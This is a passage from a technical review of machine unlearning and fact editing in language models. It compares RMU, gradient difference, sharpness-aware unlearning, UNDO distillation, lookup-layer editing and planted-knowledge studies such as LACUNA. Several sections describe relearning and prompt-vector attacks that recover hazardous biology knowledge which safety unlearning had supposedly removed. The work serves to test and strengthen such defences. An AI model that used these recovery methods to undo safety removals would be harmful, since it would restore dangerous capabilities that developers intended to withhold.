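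Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the dates so aggressively that accuracy on the knowledge meant to be retained fell to 25 percent. Retraining still restored a high score on the forgotten facts, so the need to protect other knowledge doesn't explain the failure.

Deeb and Roger also built a case in which they knew the knowledge had survived. They taught a model random birthdays through the first half of its layers, froze those layers, and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on these fell from 98 to 35 percent, while accuracy on the retain set stayed at 82 percent. Retraining on some of the forgotten birthdays brought accuracy on the others back to 83 percent. A control model that had never learned any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2 percent on the held-out ones after the same retraining. As in the smaller three-weight network described earlier, the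 downstream change only suppressed the facts, and the test detected this.

When fine-tuning had put the birthdays into the model and unlearning could change every layer, the recovery rate fell below 35 percent, close to what guessing would give, for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but it stayed high for RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so its effects are easier to reverse. They tried only one such dataset, but if the pattern holds, benchmarks like *TOFU* make unlearning look more durable than it is. The pattern would also limit what we can conclude from the last section's experiments with known storage vectors, since fine-tuning had put those facts in place too.

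The test can't prove that knowledge is gone. A method that hid each fact in a different part of the network might pass, because retraining on some facts would leave the others hidden. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent facts.

### Making the removal harder to undo

One response is to prepare for retraining in the loss itself. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, ask the optimizer for weights that keep the forget loss low even after the worst small change $\delta$ to them:

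$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \rho}\; \ell_f(\theta + \delta) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta).$$

For a small radius $\rho$, the worst change points along the gradient of the forget loss, so the first term is approximately

$$\ell_f(\theta) + \rho\,\lVert \nabla \ell_f(\theta) \rVert.$$

Suppose two settings of the weights both have a forget loss of 1, but the gradient has length 50 at the first and 5 at the second. With $\rho = 0.01$, their losses count as 1.5 and 1.05, so optimization favors the second, flatter setting, where a small change to the weights undoes less of the unlearning. This technique is sharpness-aware minimization, which researchers originally developed to help models generalize. It requires an extra gradient computation on the forget set, which raises the total per step from two to three, but no information about where the knowledge is.

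Fan, Jia and colleagues tested it on Zephyr-7B with the WMDP biology questions. The table shows accuracy on those questions and on MMLU, a broad exam. On the WMDP questions, lower is better and chance is 25 percent. The heavier retraining used three times as much text from the forget set as the lighter one.

| Method | MMLU | Before retraining | After lighter retraining | After heavier retraining |
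|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 63% |
| NPO, sharpness-aware | 42% | 26% | 30% | 55% |
| Gradient difference | 43% | 27% | 55% | 64% |
| Gradient difference, sharpness-aware | 46% | 28% | 35% | 56% |
| RMU | 57% | 34% | 61% | 64% |
| RMU, sharpness-aware | 57% | 34% | 58% | 60% |

With the ordinary methods, accuracy ends up close to the original model's. The sharpness-aware versions resist the lighter retraining well, except for RMU, but lose much of their advantage under the heavier retraining. The technique also helped when the retraining data was unrelated to biology, which matters because users fine-tune models for many purposes. The gain was small on BBC news articles, where the score for word-for-word recall after retraining was 51.5 with the technique and 56.6 without it, compared with 58.3 before unlearning. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) has since extended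 the idea to models that also process images.

RMU preserves general knowledge best but is the least robust to retraining. Fan, Jia and colleagues attribute this weakness to how few layers it changes, because RMU changes only layers 5 to 7 of 32, while retraining can change them all. When they applied the worst-case changes to layers 1 to 7 instead of 5 to 7, RMU became more robust. This suggests that restricting a change to a few layers can make it easier for retraining to undo. It doesn't prove that this is true in general, because RMU also has a different loss and nobody chose its layers for holding the knowledge.

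These numbers measure how fast knowledge returns, not whether it is still there. Fan, Jia and colleagues retrained on samples of the forget set without ensuring that the test questions were independent of them, so some of the recovery may be new learning. Slow recovery, in turn, can reflect a poor choice of retraining settings. Deeb and Roger tested a model protected by RepNoise, which scrambles a model's internal representations of harmful content. After trying many settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. A flatter loss is not evidence of removal until a similar search has failed to recover the knowledge.

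### Copying the behavior into a fresh network

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, asked what would happen if an optimizer fully achieved its unlearning objective. They trained a small language model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second on the English only, to serve as an oracle that had never learned the unwanted Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the two models hardly differed. By any behavioral test on such text, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean perfectly.

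When retrained on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle did. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The same happened with arithmetic, where multiplication and division were the skills to remove. Since both imitators had learned the same outputs from the same teacher, the difference must come from their initial weights. This is the clearest evidence that a better loss on outputs isn't enough to remove knowledge. It also provides a missing baseline for relearning speed, which is how fast a model learns something it never knew.

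In practice there is no oracle, so Lee, Foote and colleagues used an ordinary unlearned model instead. They suppressed the unwanted skill with gradient difference, RMU or a loss that makes the model's predictions as uncertain as possible on the text to be forgotten. They then distilled the suppressed model by training a new network of the same design, from random weights, on its outputs. The new networks relearned the skill much more slowly than the suppressed models did, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained without the unwanted data.

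The three-weight network shows why. Once $a$ is zero, readout A gives zero whatever the earlier weights contain, so a fresh network that learns only from A's outputs never receives that information. Distillation can therefore work only as well as the suppression before it. In arithmetic, RMU left the teacher with 6.8 percent accuracy on the unwanted problems and only 62 percent on the wanted ones, and the student distilled from it was less robust than the other students.

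Training a new network from scratch is nearly as expensive as the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid. A cheaper version, UNDO, damages the suppressed model instead of replacing it:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its scale. Distillation then repairs the damaged model until it has regained at least 95 percent of its teacher's performance on the retain set. With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the method starts from random weights. More damage makes the removal more robust and the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80 percent of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data, whereas filtering requires someone to sort all of it.

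Those figures come from the small models. Lee, Foote and colleagues also applied a milder version to Gemma-2-2B, a model with two billion weights, and tested it on the WMDP questions. It slowed relearning in every configuration they tried, but MMLU accuracy fell by 4.88 percent on average, and other robust methods achieved a similar balance between forgetting and retention. They think the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015 percent as much text as the original training. That is plausible, but they have not demonstrated the main result in a model of useful size. The skills they removed were also broad, and one had taken up half of the training data. These experiments don't show whether distillation would remove a single fact as cleanly without damaging related facts.

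Distillation therefore provides robustness without localization, at least on a small scale, but it loses most of the advantages of a weight intervention. It changes every weight, uses a large part of the compute of a full training run, and can lose any ability that the repair data don't exercise. A company that already plans to distill a large model into a smaller one can avoid most of the extra compute by unlearning first. For everyone else, the extra compute is needed because UNDO doesn't locate the knowledge and so has to damage the whole network. A developer who knew where the knowledge was stored could damage only those weights and would have much less to repair, provided that the knowledge was confined to them.

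## Changing the layers where facts are looked up

Guo and colleagues gave the main defense of localization in reply to Hase and colleagues. They agree that causal tracing is a poor guide for editing, and their own tests confirm it. They argue that this is because causal tracing often finds the components that turn a fact into an answer, so they instead edit the components that supply the fact.

### Supplying a fact and reading it out

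The argument builds on earlier studies of how models recall facts. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) found that as a model processes a subject's name, MLP blocks in the lower layers add many of the subject's attributes to the residual stream. Attention heads then extract the attribute needed to complete the prompt.

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) traced how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls the sports of about 1,500 athletes. Attention in layers 0 and 1 combines the parts of a name, such as "Michael" and "Jordan", at one token. MLP blocks 2 to 6 turn the combined name into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the sport. A few attention heads in the middle and later layers carry the sport to the end of the prompt.

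The researchers, at Google DeepMind, checked this account by simplifying the model. They replaced everything from layer 16 onward with a fixed linear readout, and accuracy fell only from 100 to 98 percent. They then removed the text before the name, replaced the attention outputs from layer 2 onward with their averages, and read the sport out after layer 6. This readout was still correct for 85 percent of athletes. So in this model, for this kind of fact, the early MLP blocks do most of the lookup without using later attention or the rest of the prompt.

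Guo and colleagues use "output tracing" for any method that scores a component only by its effect on the model's answer, such as causal tracing or its faster linear approximation, attribution patching. Fact-lookup localization instead searches for the components that add the fact to the subject's representation. In the three-weight network, output tracing would score $u$ and $a$ equally, because setting either to zero makes readout A zero. Guo and colleagues expect output tracing to do even worse in real models, because many facts share the same readout components while the lookup is spread thinly over several layers.

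### Finding the lookup layers by hand

Guo and colleagues trained probes to predict each athlete's sport from the activations at each layer. They took the lookup stage to be the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

These probes need a short list of possible answers, which CounterFact doesn't have, so the researchers used path patching for its facts. It corrupts the signal from one component to another and leaves every other route intact. They first measured how much each component directly affects the model's preference for the correct answer over an incorrect one, and labeled those with large effects as extraction. They then corrupted only the routes from each MLP block to the extraction components, and labeled the block as lookup if this changed the preference by more than 0.02. In the toy network,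 the first step would pick out $a$, and the second would pick out $u$, which affects readout A only through $a$.

The second step still measures an effect on the output, though only along certain routes. Output tracing and lookup localization are therefore less distinct for CounterFact than for the athletes.

Both procedures leave a lot to judgment. The Google DeepMind researchers wrote that they could have ended the lookup stage at almost any layer from 4 to 15, because accuracy rose smoothly. Guo and colleagues found that some attention heads after layer 2 also affected how the model represented an athlete, but left them out because earlier work had credited the MLP blocks. That choice is a concern because *Dissecting Recall* found that attention heads often hold associations between subjects and attributes in their own weights.

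The result is also far from precise. According to the first version of the paper, the lookup stage for CounterFact in Gemma-2-9B consists of MLP blocks 3 to 5, 7 to 10 and 14 to 17. These eleven blocks contain 1.13 billion weights, about an eighth of the model. Narrowing this down may not be possible, because Nanda and colleagues could not trace the lookup to particular neurons or even to a single layer.

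### The same training on different weights

Guo and colleagues ran the experiments on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. In one task, they gave 16 or 64 athletes a wrong sport, chosen from the two that each athlete doesn't play. In another, they reassigned every player of one sport to golf. They also replaced 16 or 64 CounterFact facts and, in a variant, made the 64 changes in four batches.

Every edit used ordinary fine-tuning with the loss

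$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{edit}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{retain}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{text}},$$

where the terms cover the new answers, the facts to keep and a sample of general text. Only the support varied. The supports chosen by lookup localization, by output tracing and at random all had the same number of weights. For comparison, Guo and colleagues also trained the whole model, all the MLP blocks, and a random selection of MLP blocks.

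All the methods did about equally well on prompts worded like the training data. They differed when the researchers asked about the same facts in multiple-choice form, which the training had never used. After edits to individual athletes, models trained in the lookup layers chose the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than the models in the main comparison. When the edits changed a whole sport to golf, most choices of where to train did about equally well, though the lookup layers did slightly better.

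These averages come from the December 2024 revision, which has the same abstract as the ICML 2025 version. The first version, from October 2024, covered fewer models but gives exact figures. In the table, the first three columns of numbers are for removing the sport of every basketball player from Gemma-7B without adding a new answer. The last column is for editing 16 CounterFact facts in Gemma-2-9B, where every method reduced the old answer to 0 percent on the training prompt.

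| Weights trained | Old answer, training prompt | Old answer, multiple choice | MMLU | Old CounterFact answer, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLP blocks | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% | 29.5% |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% | 39.0% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% | 41.1% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% | 48.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% | 94.4% |
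| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% | 65.1% |

Attribution patching gives the clearest case of suppression. The model never output "basketball" on the training prompt, but it selected basketball for more than three-quarters of the same players when the sport appeared in a list.

The gap between the lookup layers and all the MLP blocks is much smaller, and on basketball it isn't clearly an advantage. The list had four sports, so a model that had never learned who plays basketball would pick it about 25 percent of the time by guessing. A model that picks it only 11 percent of the time is avoiding it. By the standard of exact unlearning, the 27.9 percent left after training all the MLP blocks is therefore closer to the target. After an edit, though, the model should pick the new answer, so it should choose the old one less often than chance.

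The random components in the basketball column aren't a fair control, because the training barely worked on them. A run in the first version that changed basketball to golf gives a better comparison. In that run, training random components reduced the old answer to 1.8 percent on the training prompt, but the model still chose it 83.9 percent of the time in multiple choice, compared with 25.7 percent for the lookup layers. This is good evidence that where an edit is made can matter even when two edits look equally successful in the training format.

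The same run suggests a different explanation for the side effects. Changing fewer weights seems to have protected general knowledge, regardless of which weights were changed. MMLU accuracy was 61.1 percent after training the random components and 61.0 percent after training the lookup layers, but 56.5 percent after training the whole model.

### What retraining and probes recover

Guo and colleagues then ran the relearning test on the edited athletes, retraining each model on the true sports of half of them and testing it on the other half. Models edited at sites chosen by causal tracing recovered as much as 63 percent of the old answers, while those edited in the lookup layers recovered about 20 percent. If that figure is plain accuracy, it is lower than the 33 percent expected from guessing among three sports.

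The lookup layers' advantage mostly disappears in the appendix, which compares more sets of components. Guo and colleagues describe the whole model, all the MLP blocks, random MLP blocks and random components as "competitive" with the lookup layers. The test is therefore evidence against causal tracing, but it gives little reason to locate the lookup layers.

It also separated the methods on only one task. When the edit had changed every athlete in a sport to golf, all the models recovered fully, because retraining on half of the basketball players reveals the answer for the rest. On CounterFact, no model recovered more than 7 percent. The first version reported an advantage for the lookup layers after unlearning basketball, based on retraining with two basketball players. That test has the same problem, and the revision omits it.

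An attack through the prompt produced a similar pattern. The researchers optimized a few input vectors at the end of the prompt to bring out the old answers for half of the facts, then tested those vectors on the other half. The attack mostly failed, but for the athletes in Gemma-2-9B it recovered over 60 percent of the old answers after edits guided by output tracing, compared with less than 40 percent after training the lookup layers, all the MLP blocks or the whole model.

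Guo and colleagues looked for leftover knowledge directly by training probes on athletes they had not edited and applying them to the edited ones. Edits at sites chosen by output tracing left the early layers almost unchanged, and the probes still detected the old sport there, with peak accuracy of nearly 100 percent. After edits to the lookup layers, the probes detected the old sport less often than after any other edit, and they detected the new one earlier in the network. In Gemma-2-9B, however, training the whole model, all the MLP blocks or random MLP blocks worked about as well as editing the lookup layers.

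The old fact may still be present even if the probes give a different answer. The researchers trained one probe for each sport and took the sport with the highest score as the answer. Suppose an athlete scores 3 for basketball and 0 for baseball, and an edit adds 5 to baseball and changes nothing else. The answer is now baseball, although the basketball signal is as strong as before. In a comment on *Fact Finding*, Nanda makes a similar complaint about ROME, saying that it inserts louder facts that drown out the old ones.

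The probe result also follows partly from the experimental design. If all the later layers are frozen, the early MLP blocks can change the answer only by changing the representation they pass on, which is what the probes measure. If the later layers can change too, the optimizer may leave that representation alone and change how the later layers use it.

### Whether output tracing really finds the readout

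Guo and colleagues' counts give mixed support to their explanation of why output tracing fails. For CounterFact in Gemma-2-9B, attribution patching selected 60 percent of the weights in the extraction MLP blocks and only 9 percent of those in the lookup blocks, which fits the explanation well. But causal tracing selected 30 percent of the extraction MLP weights and 36 percent of the lookup weights, slightly favoring the lookup stage. In the other two models, causal tracing pointed to later layers.

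They also trained masks that edit a model by setting chosen weights to zero, and counted where about six million zeros fell. With causal tracing, the masks removed nearly the same share of the extraction MLP weights (0.15 percent) as of the lookup weights (0.13 percent). When the masks could fall anywhere in the model, they removed 1.3 percent of the extraction heads' weights and 0.10 percent of the lookup weights. So unrestricted optimization did target the readout, at least when it could only delete weights.

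*The Anatomy of an Edit* found something similar for several standard editing methods. When an edit succeeds, it is mostly attention in the middle and later layers that promotes the new answer. This is consistent with such edits acting on the readout, but attention would also carry a fact that an edit had changed at its source, so the finding doesn't show which of the two happened.

*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) suggests that ordinary unlearning makes harmful circuits dormant, after which backpropagation can no longer reach them. This could be why an optimizer stops at the readout. The same thing happens in the toy network. The slope of the loss with respect to $u$ is $y_A a$, so once $a$ reaches zero, $u$ receives no gradient, however much information it still holds. Freezing $a$ at 3 would force the optimizer to change $u$.

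### Training early MLP blocks by rule of thumb

If the benefit comes from freezing the later layers, a developer might not need probes or path patching. For the athletes, the hand analysis picked nearly the same range in three different models, and training the MLP blocks from layer 2 to layer 8 without any analysis would have made almost the same edits. MEMIT already used a similar range. Counting from zero, it edits layers 3 to 8 of the 28 in GPT-J (4 to 9 when counted from one), while the lookup layers for athletes in Gemma-7B, which also has 28, are 2 to 7. Meng and colleagues chose their range by causal tracing, however, so a form of output tracing had already led to roughly this part of the network.

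Guo and colleagues didn't test such a rule. Their closest baselines trained all the MLP blocks or a random selection of them. Training the lookup layers beat both in multiple choice on every task, so "train only MLP blocks" is too crude a rule. The advantage was largest on CounterFact, where the lookup blocks are scattered and a simple range would fit them less well. The study lacks a run on an unbroken range of early blocks chosen without any analysis, and another on an equally large range just after the lookup stage.

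Differences in tuning complicate the comparison with the whole model. Guo and colleagues chose learning rates by how well each edit worked in the training format, without using the multiple-choice results. But in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task that they list, the lookup layers had a higher learning rate than the whole model, in one case ten times higher. With 64 athletes in Gemma-7B, the loss on the new answers also had 25 times as much weight. Larger steps might make an edit carry over to other formats. Among the athlete edits, only Gemma-2-9B had a higher rate for the whole model, and only there did whole-model training do about as well on the probes. This is only one case, but Wang and Veitch warned about this kind of difference when they asked for the best edit at each site. The comparison with random MLP blocks avoids this problem because those blocks used the lookup layers'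 settings, although the settings may not have suited them.

Later studies disagree about which layers a rule of thumb should name:

- *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) unlearned facts from Llama-3.2-1B, a model with a billion weights. Training only layers 1 to 4 lowered its main measure of remaining knowledge from 5.80 to 4.80, while training eight mostly middle and late layers lowered it to 1.30 with no loss of general usefulness. The second set was larger, though, and late layers are where one would expect suppression to be easiest.
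- *Where Identity Lives* (2026) removed knowledge of people's identities from models that process images and text. The MLP blocks that causal tracing ranked highest were the only ones that combined substantial forgetting with good retention. Random blocks forgot the targets only by losing much of the rest. Attention also had a strong causal-tracing peak, but training it removed very little.
- *KUDA* (2026) likewise got better results in layers where the MLP block had a large causal effect than in layers where attention did.

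The last two results complicate a simple contrast between output tracing and lookup. They suggest that measuring effects on the output can work if the search is limited to MLP blocks. But this limit isn't always enough. Guo and colleagues included versions of causal tracing and attribution patching with it, and causal tracing still failed the relearning test on the athletes.

A rule about MLP blocks may also fail in some families of models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) blocked parts of several models and measured how much information about the subject disappeared. In GPT and LLaMA models, blocking the early MLP layers caused the largest loss. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model based on Qwen, blocking early attention also caused a large loss. Guo and colleagues tested only Gemma and Llama models and excluded attention from their lookup sites,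 so their method might miss part of the lookup in a Qwen model. A developer working with a new family would need to do some localization to know whether the rule applies.

Guo and colleagues' findings don't contradict the experiment with facts trained into known value vectors, in which Lee and colleagues found no advantage for the storage site. That experiment compared two random sets of value vectors, not an early stage with a later one, and didn't test multiple-choice questions or relearning. Its strength over this work is that the storage site was known. Guo and colleagues inferred the lookup stage from activations and the effects of patching, and had no independent record of which weights in Gemma or Llama hold an athlete's sport.

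## Models in which the storage site is known

Researchers cannot look up which weights of an ordinary language model hold a fact such as an athlete's sport, but they can build a model in which they know the answer by allowing only certain weights to learn the fact. Lee and colleagues did this with a tenth of the value vectors and found that unlearning worked about as well when it changed other weights. Two studies from 2026 also planted knowledge in known weights, and their conclusions appear to contradict each other. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, conclude that removal lasts better when it changes the weights that hold the data, while Qian and colleagues conclude that knowing the storage site does little to identify the best place to intervene.

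Planting the knowledge also avoids a circular argument. Testing one localization method against the weights that another identifies shows only whether the two methods agree. Boglioni and colleagues fixed the storage site before the model had seen any of the data, so they knew the site without relying on a localization method.

### Personal data in a random twentieth of the weights

Boglioni and colleagues used two open models, OLMo 2 with one billion weights and OLMo 3 with seven billion. They took 1,200 invented people from a synthetic dataset that spreads each person's details over wiki-style articles, social media posts, forum discussions and reviews. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5 percent of the weights, with no overlap between groups. They excluded the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two transformer layers from the selection.

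They then continued the models' pretraining on ordinary text mixed with texts and questions about the invented people. When a text concerned someone in group $g$, the training step for weight $j$ was in essence

$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\, m^{(g)}_j \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j},$$

where $m^{(g)}_j$ is 1 if the weight belongs to the group's 5 percent and 0 otherwise. Ordinary text could still change every weight. The chosen weights therefore hold the personal data but also keep doing their share of the model's other work. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed.

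The data to be forgotten came from three of the groups and the data to be retained from the other three. Each group had 5 percent of the eligible weights, so the storage site for the forget set is 15 percent of them, or roughly a billion weights in the larger model. Boglioni and colleagues could not make the site much smaller, because neither model memorized enough to be useful when each group had only 1 or 2 percent of the weights. Even at 5 percent, the models memorized less than models that could use all their weights.

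Boglioni and colleagues also tried groups made of whole attention heads and whole MLP neurons. The models memorized about as much as they did with individually scattered weights. The researchers chose the scattered version because it needs no assumptions about a model's architecture.

The researchers tested four kinds of personal detail: email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's license numbers. For each kind, they picked 200 people whose details the model could reproduce, half to forget and half to retain. They then applied SimNPO, which can change any weight, and AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which first select the components to change. They also built OracleGrad, which uses plain gradient difference but can change only the weights that store the forget groups' data. Developers of ordinary models could not run OracleGrad, because they would have to know in advance which weights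 store the data.

### Measuring localization precision

Localization precision is a score for how well an intervention's changes single out the storage site. Each weight first gets a score $s$. The simplest is the size of its change during unlearning. Others measure whether the weight moved back toward its value before the planting, or whether it moved more than it did when the same method ran on a comparison model. The precision is then an AUROC:

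$$\text{precision} = P(s_{\text{in}} > s_{\text{out}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s_{\text{in}} = s_{\text{out}}),$$

where $s_{\text{in}}$ belongs to a randomly drawn storage weight and $s_{\text{out}}$ to a randomly drawn weight from elsewhere. Suppose two storage weights change by 0.5 and 0.2, and three other weights change by 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The storage weight changes more in five of the six possible pairs, so the precision is 5/6, or 0.83. Chance gives 0.5. For each method, Boglioni and colleagues reported whichever score made it look most precise.

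The table shows their results for email addresses. The forget and retain columns give the share of tokens in the model's answers that match the true ones.

| Method | 1B: forget | 1B: retain | 1B: precision | 7B: forget | 7B: change in MMLU | 7B: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 | 37.1% | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 | 1.6% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
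| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100.0% | 0.515 | 9.8% | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100.0% | 0.915 | 1.6% | −1.5 | 0.911 |

SimNPO suppressed most of the email addresses in the smaller model and left the retained answers intact, but its changes hardly favored the storage site. Even the small excess over 0.5 is not specific to the forget set. When Boglioni and colleagues also counted the retained people's storage weights as hits, SimNPO's score rose from 0.515 to 0.519. If SimNPO changed both sets of storage weights to the same slight extra degree, the narrower score would be about 0.516, close to the observed 0.515, because the retained 15 percent would count as misses.

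Much of this imprecision follows from how the researchers scattered the data. In a weight matrix, the slope of the loss for one entry is the product of the value coming into it and the error signal at its output, whether or not that entry learned the fact. Suppose an output is $w_1 + w_2$, both weights start at 0, and planting the fact raises $w_1$ to 2. If an optimizer then pushes the output back to 0, the slope is the same for both weights, so each falls by 1, leaving $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -1$. The output is right, but the precision is 0.5 and half of the planted change is still in $w_1$.

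Methods that choose whole components can't raise their score by picking the right matrices, because every large matrix contains about the same share of storage weights. Boglioni and colleagues also scored MemFlex and AlphaEdit within the components those methods had changed, and precision didn't improve. The researchers then trained a classifier to detect the masks from the finished weights, and it scored 0.485, compared with 0.438 for random guessing. A method may therefore need a copy of the model from before the planting to do well on this test.

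OracleGrad's high precision also follows from its design, since it can change only weights inside the storage site. Its precision would presumably have been 1 if every permitted weight had changed. If the best score was the size of the change, a precision of 0.915 means that about 17 percent of the permitted weights did not change.

The side effects are more informative. In the 7B model, SimNPO lowered accuracy on MMLU, the broad exam, by 25 to 31 percentage points, depending on the kind of detail, while OracleGrad never lowered it by more than 1.5 points. However, MemFlex did equally well on MMLU with a precision of 0.5, and it removed nearly all the email addresses. So protecting general ability doesn't seem to require changing the right weights. After MemFlex, the model's most likely answers about the retained people stayed correct, but their probability fell to about 25 percent when the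 details to forget were birth cities, 9 percent when they were driver's license numbers, and almost nothing in the other two cases. After OracleGrad, it always stayed above 99 percent.

OracleGrad didn't always remove the most knowledge, either. When the smaller model was asked about phone numbers it was supposed to forget, 6.3 percent of the tokens in its answers were still correct after OracleGrad, compared with 1.7 percent after SimNPO and 1.5 percent after MemFlex.

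### Which details come back

Boglioni and colleagues then tried to recover the forgotten details. They fine-tuned each altered model to answer questions about other people, whose details it still retained. They then tested each model on 100 forgotten people and counted how many had a detail leaked at least once in 200 attempts. The fine-tuning data contained nothing about the forgotten people, which makes this a relearning test.

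For email addresses, the result favors precise intervention. AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked large parts of the forget set, SimNPO leaked less, and OracleGrad leaked least. The order did not hold for everything else:

- For phone numbers and driver's license numbers, SimNPO was as resistant as OracleGrad.
- MemFlex leaked no phone numbers at all from the 7B model, despite its precision of 0.5.
- The driver's license numbers that leaked after SimNPO and after OracleGrad belonged to exactly the same people. Few leaked, but Boglioni and colleagues suspect that some people's details are simply harder to remove.

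The attack was mild because it trained only small LoRA adapters in the last two layers, repeating the procedure that had first taught the models to answer questions. Someone who has downloaded the weights can retrain every layer, as Deeb and Roger did when they recovered most of the knowledge that standard methods had supposedly removed. The 7B model leaked much less than the 1B model, but Boglioni and colleagues say they can't tell whether the larger model is more robust or their attack is too simple for it. A stronger attack could also reveal a difference between two methods that appear tied because both leak very little.

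A larger problem is that Boglioni and colleagues report no control run applying gradient difference to a random 15 percent of the weights from outside the storage site. OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in which weights it changes, how many it changes, and its loss. The control might have leaked as little as OracleGrad, which would mean the benefit came from changing fewer weights or from the different loss. Their result is consistent with a benefit from precision, but it doesn't isolate one. Lee and colleagues included such a control, but they didn't retrain their models afterward.

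The choice of questions also makes the task easier. Some methods did badly when the forget set and the retain set both contained, say, email addresses, so Boglioni and colleagues always used different kinds of detail for the two. A model that stopped giving out anyone's email address could therefore pass the retain test. Such a model would be suppressing a whole type of answer, and a little training on questions about other people might well undo that. This may explain some of the leaks.

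OracleGrad also had an advantage in that its support, by construction, contained none of the weights in which the retained people's data had been planted. If all of a model's weights had been trained on everyone's data, even a perfect map of one person's data might include weights that other people's data depend on.

### Why storage and the best intervention agreed on 17 facts

Qian and colleagues compared two coarser sites, Qwen2.5-7B's original weights and an added LoRA component. They used NPO to unlearn each of 36 planted facts twice, once through each site, with about six million trainable parameters in both runs. Unlearning through LoRA worked better for 35 facts. The better site was the one where the fact was stored in 17 cases, about as many as would be expected if the facts were split evenly between the two sites.

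Suppose that $n$ of the 36 facts were stored in the LoRA component. LoRA was the better place for all but one fact. The better place therefore matched the storage site for $n - 1$ facts if the exception was stored in the LoRA component, and for $n + 1$ if it was stored in the original weights. For the number of matches to be 17, $n$ has to be 18 or 16.

Qian and colleagues don't state the split, but it follows from their other figures. An AUROC compares every fact in one place with every fact in the other, so eighteen facts in each place give $18 \times 18 = 324$ comparisons. The AUROC of their localization method, 0.98148 before rounding, is 318/324, and a second version of the score, reported as 0.92593, is 300/324. So the facts were split evenly, agreement could only have been 17 or 19, and the exception was a fact in the LoRA component that was easier to unlearn through the original weights.

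No localization method could have changed how often the storage site matched the winning strategy. If the researchers had planted all 36 facts in the LoRA component and LoRA had still won 35 times, the two would have matched for 35 of the 36 facts under the same procedure.

A more informative test is whether LoRA's lead shrank when the fact was in the original weights, as it should if storage matters. LoRA scored 0.19 higher on average, with a 95 percent interval from 0.16 to 0.22. The localization score had a correlation of −0.23 with this lead, which is indistinguishable from zero with 36 facts. The experiment therefore gives no sign of a large effect of storage, though it could have missed a small one.

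### Predicting the effect of an update

Qian and colleagues propose instead to choose weights by what would happen if the optimizer changed them. Their measure, the Intervention Score, treats each value vector in an MLP block as one group of weights and predicts the effect of a small unlearning step that changes only that group.

Let $u_0$ be the direction of the unlearning step at the start and $P_g$ the operation that keeps only the part of it in group $g$. The researchers measure a loss $\ell_q$ on four small sets of examples: the material to forget ($F$), the material to retain ($R$), other behavior that needs protection ($P$) and neutral text ($N$). For each set,

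$$e_{g,q} = -\langle P_g \nabla \ell_q,\; P_g u_0 \rangle$$

is the predicted rise in the loss per unit of step size. A rise on the forget examples means forgetting, while a rise on the retain or protected examples means collateral damage. Any movement on neutral text, up or down, suggests that the change is unspecific. The score combines the four:

$$\text{Intervention Score} = \frac{f_g - d_g}{n_g + \epsilon}.$$

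Here $f_g$ is the predicted effect on the forget examples. The damage $d_g$ is the larger of the effects on the retain and protected examples, or zero if neither is positive. The term $n_g$ is the absolute value of the effect on neutral text, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose one group has a predicted forgetting effect of 4, does damage of 3 on the retain set and 1 on the protected set, and moves neutral text by 0.5. Ignoring $\epsilon$, its score is $(4 - 3)/0.5 = 2$. A second group has a forgetting effect of 2, but its worst damage is 0.2 and it moves neutral text by 0.3, so it scores $(2 - 0.2)/0.3 = 6$. Ranking groups only by the strength of their link to the forget set would put the first group ahead, but the second has the higher Intervention Score. The developer ranks all the groups by this score and adds them to the support, highest first,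 until it reaches a preset size.

Because $u_0$ comes from the unlearning loss, a different loss can produce a different ranking. On a variant of *TOFU*, the supports chosen for NPO and SimNPO had an overlap of 0.143 (the number of shared groups divided by the number of groups in either support). If two supports are the same size, this means each shares only a quarter of its groups with the other. The model and its stored knowledge were the same for both losses, so no single map of storage could have matched both supports.

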